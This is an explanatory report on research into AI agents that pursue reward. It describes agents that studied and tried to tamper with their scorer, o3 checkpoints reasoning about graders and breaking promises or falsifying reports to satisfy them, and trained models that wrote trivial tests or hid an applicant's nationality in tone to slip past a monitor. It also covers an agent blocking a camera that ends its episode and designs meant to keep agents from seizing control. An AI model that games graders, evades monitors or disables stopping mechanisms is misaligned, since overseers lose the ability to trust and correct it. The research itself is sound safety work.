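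*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports what METR and Redwood Research found after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents' most common motive was to learn how the scorer in their test worked so they could trick or tamper with it. This was attempted tampering in pursuit of a score, whether or not the score was their final goal.

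### Models that reason about their graders

A model's written reasoning can give some indication of its motive. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines checkpoints (saved copies) of o3 from a stretch of reinforcement learning before any safety training. "Metagaming" means reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the task as presented. In one test, o3 considered which answers would "maximize final reward".

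During a stretch of training that included no alignment tests, o3 became more likely to remark, when given such a test, that it might be in one. The share of responses containing this remark rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Metagaming in general also increased on difficult engineering tasks. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because in one test metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length. Later checkpoints were also more likely to search their environment for a grading program.

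Later training, including safety training, had uneven effects. On an impossible coding task, the rate of metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent and misconduct from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. OpenAI's researchers could not tell whether the model now behaved well for better reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about graders. Metagaming was rare in everyday use, appearing in about 0.03 per cent of ChatGPT's turns in one sample.

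Written reasoning is good evidence when a model needs it to reach an answer. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) says that when models could use a clue only by reasoning about it in writing, an automated monitor could almost always tell that they had used it. Simpler thoughts about a grader may leave no written trace. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of a grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation had been helping it score well.

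A sceptic in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* sees nothing odd in metagaming. Some real-world process produces a language model's input, and any capable model will weigh hypotheses about what that process is. If the input looks like a test, the model may well say so. This is a good objection to treating the reasoning itself as proof of a motive. One of the researchers replied that they had since tested whether a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about the grader.

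*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simple version of that test. The user asks for an odd or an even number, and a stray block of data indicates that the opposite kind will earn a reward. Late in its capabilities training, o3 followed this hint more often than it had earlier. It did so when the label was "reward", and increasingly when it was "score" or "grade", but not when it was "cost" or "loss", so it was not just copying the most conspicuous item in the prompt. Warnings that following the hint would be misaligned, or that a human would review its reasoning, did not stop it entirely. The finished o3 followed the hint less often than the late checkpoint.

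A model that gives up the task for the reward comes close to Turner's definition of a reward optimiser. The test's weakness is that the model might read the hint as a clue to what the researchers really want, or recognise the set-up as a trap.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, tried to avoid this problem by changing the model's beliefs through training instead of the prompt. They wrote thousands of synthetic articles, memos and other documents describing what different parties prefer, and trained the model on them. The documents never showed an AI acting on those preferences.

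Each experiment uses two copies of a model. One learns that the grader prefers a feature *f*, such as a particular way of building a list in Python, while the developer prefers the alternative. The other copy learns the reverse. With *R* for how often a copy's code contains *f*, *G* for the grader and *D* for the developer, the measure is

$$R(G_f,\,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},\,D_f)$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers set the two parties' preferences against each other because, in earlier trials, a model that learned only one party's preference often assumed that the others shared it. They checked the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one the user and one the developer. The method identified the right party in most tests, though the model trained to please users often leaned towards the grader.

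They then applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training. Gaps between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little, so the model had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

In one test of honesty, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it cannot complete its coding task without that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

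| Checkpoint | Breaks its promise if it believes the grader rewards completion | Breaks its promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

When the model believes that the grader rewards completion, its odds of breaking a promise roughly double at the early checkpoint and rise almost 70-fold at the late one. With that belief, the model at the late checkpoint broke its promise 87 per cent of the time, close to the rate before the researchers changed any beliefs. A second test, in which the model could falsify official reports, gave a similar pattern.

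The same measure shows a difference between the two models that learned to edit their tests. On one coding feature, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that Redwood Research had trained. In the other model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The synthetic documents contain nothing about editing tests, so at least the first model seems to have learned a broader tendency to satisfy graders as well as the specific habit of editing tests. A model can also have either one without the other. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, notes that a model may skip difficult tests out of habit without thinking about reward, while a model that seeks reward may find that honest work is the best way to get it.

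Of all these experiments, this one gives the strongest evidence that a network trained by reward can come to pursue reward. It counts against any confident prediction that reward will stay a minor motive, though Turner had allowed that varied training might strengthen that motive. But the trend comes from a single training run, the tasks are mostly short, and the checkpoints had received no safety training. The researchers also had to retrain each model to measure it, and they can't rule out that the retraining changed more than the intended beliefs.

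The measure also does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval for another purpose, such as preventing its developers from modifying it. Readers of the toy experiment disagreed about which kind of model the late o3 checkpoint was. One thought that a model with a hidden long-term goal would not reveal itself over a random number. One of the experimenters replied that such a model could reasonably expect no serious retraining as a result, and concluded that nobody can yet tell which kind it was.

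Cohen is right that this difference hardly matters for predicting what a model will do in a graded task, but it matters a great deal once graders can no longer control the model. A model that wants approval for its own sake would have a motive to secure the source of approval, as in the 2022 argument, while a model that sought approval only to protect another goal could stop trying to please graders and pursue that goal. Both predictions concern long-range plans, but the promise test lasts for one coding task and doesn't offer the model a chance to give up reward now in exchange for control over its reward later.

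## Designs that break one of the premises

The experiments on o3 don't show whether a trained network would make long-range plans to secure its reward. A designer can prepare for that possibility by building the agent so that such a plan would gain it nothing, even if it pursues reward. On Hear This Idea, Cohen discussed several ways to do this. Short-sighted agents don't plan as far ahead as the argument assumes. Risk-averse agents won't accept a loss to test where reward comes from. Agents that imitate people don't choose their actions by expected reward.

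### A sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines a short horizon with physical isolation. Its boxed myopic agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Episodes have a fixed length, and the agent maximizes only the reward in the current episode. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, every remaining step gets a reward of 0, and the episode ends before the door unlocks. By the time the operator can do anything outside on the agent's behalf, the agent has already received all of its reward for that episode.

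BoMAI plans with the single most probable model of its world. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions, more often when the agent expects to learn more from it. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of the mentor choosing the actions falls to zero and that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would.

The room alone isn't enough, because the agent could still hold either a distal or a proximal model of reward. In the distal model, reward is what the operator entered. In the proximal model, it is whatever the computer's memory holds for that episode, even after the episode is over. Both models fit the agent's experience if nobody has ever altered the memory. An agent that believed the proximal model could try to trick the operator into starting a process, after leaving the room, that overwrites the stored rewards. A causal diagram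 of the room that shows no path from the outside world to the current episode's rewards is reassuring only if the agent's own model matches it.

Cohen and colleagues therefore change the agent's prior. Each hypothesis gets limited memory to compute what happens during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. They multiply the hypothesis's prior weight by a constant below 1 for each cell of the limited memory. If the constant is one half, 20 extra cells cut the weight by a factor of about a million. A hypothesis in which only the room affects the current rewards can wait until the episode ends to simulate the rest of the world. If those rewards instead depend on what the operator later does outside, the hypothesis has to simulate the outside world during the episode, which should take more of the limited memory.

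The safety theorem concerns "benign" models, in which an episode's rewards do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. As the constant approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually plans only with benign models approaches 1. The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. As preliminary evidence, Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simulated control tasks on a public leaderboard. Successful networks tended to be larger in larger environments, ranging from 20 units wide for a task with two state variables to 1,600 for one with 24. This evidence is very indirect, because it compares networks for different tasks, while the assumption is about different models of the same room.

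The theorem also requires a room that lets no information out. Cohen and colleagues' design puts the operator in a glass box, surrounded in turn by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum and a second concrete box with a cage that blocks radio waves. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. The operator types by blocking laser beams. Cohen and colleagues also consider signalling by neutrinos, but a human body stops only about one neutrino every few years. They think a nation or a large company could afford to build this design.

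The proof covers only the long run. For the early episodes, there is only an informal argument that the agent will learn that an open door means no more reward well before it understands the outside world. The algorithm also requires far too much computation to run. Even if it worked perfectly, the agent would have a reason to give convincing answers whether or not they were correct, and because it is indifferent to the outside world, it would have no reason to make its advice safe to follow. The greenhouse agent could not use this design, because it has to open real vents while the grower comes and goes.

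### One step at a time

*MONA* applies the short horizon during training and uses an overseer's approval to supply foresight. Its three experiments compare this method to ordinary reinforcement learning with the same rewards.

In one experiment, the agent can interfere with a sensor. Two blocks stand on a grid, and a camera watches a hole. The agent gets 1 each time it pushes a block into the hole and loses 0.01 at every step. The episode ends when the camera sees a block go in, so an agent that leaves the camera unobstructed scores only once. An agent that first pushes a block into the camera's line of sight can score twice. If, for illustration, scoring once takes 10 steps and blocking the camera to score twice takes 40, the totals are 0.9 and 1.6. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera. The *MONA* agent did not, because blocking the camera earned neither immediate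 reward nor approval.

The researchers had calculated the approval from a policy that did the task honestly, so this overseer never made a mistake. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably. Even with a lot of noise, they found horizons at which it did well without touching the camera. The camera only ended the episode, so the agent gained by disabling a stopping mechanism. This is closer to disabling an off switch than to showing the camera a false number.

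In the other two experiments, the researchers trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 language model. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests. It earned high observed reward, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with *MONA* earned less observed reward and wrote better code.

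In the remaining experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way hid nationality in the tone of its rewrite, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its performance fell sharply, but the *MONA* model's didn't change.

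Approval has to come from a judgement about the step and not from its results. In a variation on the loan task, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish each application and used the outcome as approval for the first step. The model being trained soon learned to pass nationality to the frozen copy.

This restriction can keep an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer does not recognize. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have been unlikely to approve it in advance, so a *MONA* agent would probably never learn it. The researchers did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct. They also warned that it only removes an incentive that training would otherwise create. A language model that learns to predict one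 word at a time still writes coherent paragraphs, and a model that learned from single-step rewards could likewise pursue a long plan for some other reason.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, keep the long horizon and change how the agent deals with uncertainty. The agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a share β of its belief. It then chooses the policy π whose worst result under any of these models is best:

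$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{\nu\in M^\beta}V_\nu^\pi$$

Here *M*^β^ is the set of models the agent keeps, and *V* is the discounted reward it would expect if the model ν were true.

Pessimism changes the value of testing where reward comes from. In the earlier example, honest service earned 0.8 a step, a test cost one step's reward, and an agent that confirmed the proximal model could then earn 1 a step. The pessimistic agent compares the worst cases over *m* steps:

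| Plan | If the distal model is true | If the proximal model is true | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve throughout | 0.8*m* | 0.8*m* | 0.8*m* |
| Test first | 0.8(*m* − 1) | *m* − 1 | 0.8(*m* − 1) |

Testing always has the lower worst-case reward, so the agent never tests, however far ahead it looks. An agent that averaged over the two models would test once *m* exceeded 1 + 4/*p*. Cohen and Hutter make this argument in words, in an appendix they call informal. The argument holds only while the distal model remains in the set. A typing error by the grower could rule that model out without any test, and an agent left with only the proximal model would have no reason not to take the keyboard.

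Their main theorem offers protection even then. Take any event *E* that has never happened, such as the agent seizing the keyboard. Among the agent's hypotheses is one that matches the true world μ exactly until *E* happens, after which reward is 0 for ever. Until *E* happens, no evidence can separate this hypothesis from the truth, so its weight stays at a fixed fraction *c*~*E*~ of the true model's weight. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps the hypothesis, and every plan that causes *E* has a worst case of 0. The agent then prefers another plan or, if every plan has a worst case of 0, hands the decision to a human mentor. With *w*(μ) for the prior weight of the true world, the probability that the agent never causes *E* for the first time is at least

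$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

Suppose the true model starts with a weight of 0.5 and describing *E* adds 10 bits to it, which makes *c*~*E*~ about one in a thousand. A 99 per cent guarantee then requires β to be about 0.999995. The designer doesn't have to define a catastrophe or be able to recognise one, but can't calculate how much pessimism is enough without knowing *c*~*E*~ and *w*(μ).

The theorem covers harmless novelties as well as disasters, so caution reduces performance. The agent also asks the mentor to act when the mentor might do much better than the agent would in its own worst case. Cohen and Hutter prove that these requests die out and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor. It can also do better. For example, if heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 1/2, and the mentor picks by flipping a fair coin, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half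 the time. Cohen and Hutter expect larger gains in complicated worlds but have no proof. The protection also depends on the mentor, because anything the mentor has already done counts as a precedent.

Like BoMAI, the ideal agent needs far too much computation to build. Cohen said on Hear This Idea that he had been trying to make a practical pessimistic learner that models the world with a Gaussian process, a statistical method, but that something wasn't working.

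### Copying people

An imitator tries to act as a person would, so it doesn't need reward. But its mistakes can lead it into situations that the person would never have reached and that its training data don't cover. Most theory avoids this problem by assuming that the environment restarts. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies an imitator that never gets a restart and can at any time request help from the person it copies.

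The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator, the person it imitates. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. Suppose one model assigns a probability of 0.7 to watering the plants and 0.3 to opening the vents, while another assigns 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator waters with probability 0.6 and opens the vents with probability 0.3. With the remaining probability, 0.1, it asks the demonstrator to choose. As the models' predictions converge, it asks less often, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of asking tends to zero. They also prove a limit on how much more likely a bad event can become when the imitator acts in the demonstrator's place.

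One experiment tested the method on an imaginary travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. A client quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching that client's tastes. The imitator began with about half a million possible models of the travel agent. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, or on roughly 4 per cent of the occasions when a client needed a recommendation, and no client quit. The true model was always among those it considered, which won't be the case when it imitates real people.

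Developers use reinforcement learning mainly to find better behaviour than anyone can demonstrate, and imitation gives up that advantage. Many therefore compromise by training an agent for reward while penalising it for behaving differently from an imitator.

### When the penalty is too cheap

In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen criticised the main safety proposals from OpenAI and DeepMind but exempted agents that stay very close to a policy that imitates people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues later showed in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that the penalty for departing from such a policy may fail when the policy is a learned model, which is a serious problem for the exemption.

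The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the agent's policy π departs from a base policy π~0~:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

The penalty is large when the agent often does something the base policy almost never does. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the policy that best trades this penalty against reward:

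$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)}$$

Here *r* is the reward in units of the penalty's strength, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the base policy tampers with probability one in a million, tampering has a reward of 20, and everything else has a reward of 0. The best policy then tampers 99.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent if the reward for tampering is 10. If the base policy never tampers, neither does the best policy, whatever the reward.

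A trustworthy grower would never tamper, but a learned imitator of the grower has to assign some probability to tampering, as it does to any action that its training data don't rule out, especially in new situations. An agent that copied the imitator exactly would incur no penalty, but its distance from the grower by the same measure would be infinite, because it would sometimes do what the grower never does.

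Cohen and colleagues prove that this gap remains even with a lot of data. Their ideal imitator considers every computable model of the demonstrator and gives shorter ones more weight. Each model has a slightly longer variant that behaves identically until some new event, then switches to getting as much reward as possible, so no earlier data can count against it. The agent can wait for the event and then follow the switched model. The total penalty depends only on the extra length, which is small if the event and the goal are simple to describe. More data help very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

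The pessimistic agent is safe because it considers hypotheses that match the truth until something new happens. It plans for the worst case, so it avoids actions that would turn out badly under those hypotheses. An imitator that averages over the same kind of hypotheses gives the bad ones a little probability, which a reward maximiser can exploit.

Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher, rewarding it after each reply from a simulated student according to how positive the reply sounded. The base policy was Mixtral, an open model. They limited the total KL divergence from the base policy to 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation. Ten nats is enough to make certain something that the base policy would do once in about 22,000 conversations. The agent used much of the permitted divergence early in the conversation to start saying nothing. Once both sides were silent,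 staying silent added little divergence, and each empty reply from the student still earned a neutral reward of 0.5.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher kept answering with silence in even one in 22,000 of the conversations Mixtral was trained on. GPT-3.5 rated the base model's conversations above those of the 10-nat agent about 85 per cent of the time. The experiment confirms that a reward maximiser can amplify simple behaviour to which the imitator should have given a very low probability. But the teacher could not interfere with its reward, and the systems were too weak to test the full theorem.

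The proposed remedy is to use the imitator that asks for help as the base policy. With high probability, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the real demonstrator would, so the penalty for straying from the demonstrator is at least as large as it should be. An action the demonstrator would never take then carries an infinite penalty. Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator at the scale of a language model. An agent held close to it would also sometimes have to stop and ask for help, and could surpass people only to a limited degree.

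### When reward stops arriving

Designers can also prevent the test by stopping reward after training. But, as in the earlier calculation, an agent that averages over both models will still cover the camera if it loses almost nothing by doing so.

Pessimism would remove that remaining motive. Let *b* again be the number on the magic box and *c* the number the camera sees. An agent that plans for the worse of the two models tries to raise

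$$\min(b,\,c)$$

If both numbers are 0.8, holding a 1 in front of the lens raises *c* but leaves the minimum at 0.8. If this takes effort away from improving the world, *b* falls, and the minimum falls with it. The agent can do better only by raising the number on the box while the camera still reports at least that much. It might still seek power in order to raise that number, as Cohen says of agents that are sure of the distal model.

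The timing matters because one typing error during training could refute the distal model before reward stops. The agent also loses the chance to correct a misunderstanding of its task. A language model that has finished training before release seems to fit this description, unless it expects its developers to train it further on what it does after release. It would then have reason to expect more rewards later.

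### A ban on capable planners

None of these designs yet combines a safety proof with a practical algorithm. In a *Science* article of April 2024, Cohen and colleagues call for a ban on building capable long-term planners, because tests are unlikely to expose the danger. A test realistic enough to fool such an agent might also give it a real opportunity to escape control. They also propose mandatory reporting and strict controls on the resources needed to build such agents.

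One difficulty is deciding which agents the ban covers. Nobody can read a trained network's horizon off its parameters, although AIXI's is explicit in its formula. The training method is an imperfect guide, because short-sighted training can still produce long-range behaviour, as *MONA* concedes. A plainly worded ban would also forbid the pessimistic agent, which plans far ahead but is one of the few designs with a safety theorem. Cohen accepts that a practical law might prohibit many agents that aren't dangerous. People who share Turner's view of training would add that many of the prohibited agents would never have aimed at reward.

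Enforcement may be even harder, since one permissive country could defeat the ban. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen gave deliberately optimistic odds that governments would pass a law against dangerous agents: 90 per cent for the European Union, 75 per cent for China and 60 per cent for the United States. He gave a 30 per cent chance that every wealthy jurisdiction where developers might want to live would pass such a law, and a 20 per cent chance that governments would also enforce the laws successfully.

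Neither the European Union's AI Act nor California's SB 53 forbids an agent because of how far ahead it plans. The AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26. Both laws require large developers to report serious incidents, which resembles the reporting part of the *Science* proposal.

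*Position* (2025) argues that rules for AI agents should depend on the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously, not on the scale of computation. Such rules would bring the law closer to Cohen's concern, but they would still treat a long series of short-sighted steps, each approved by an overseer, much like a single long plan.
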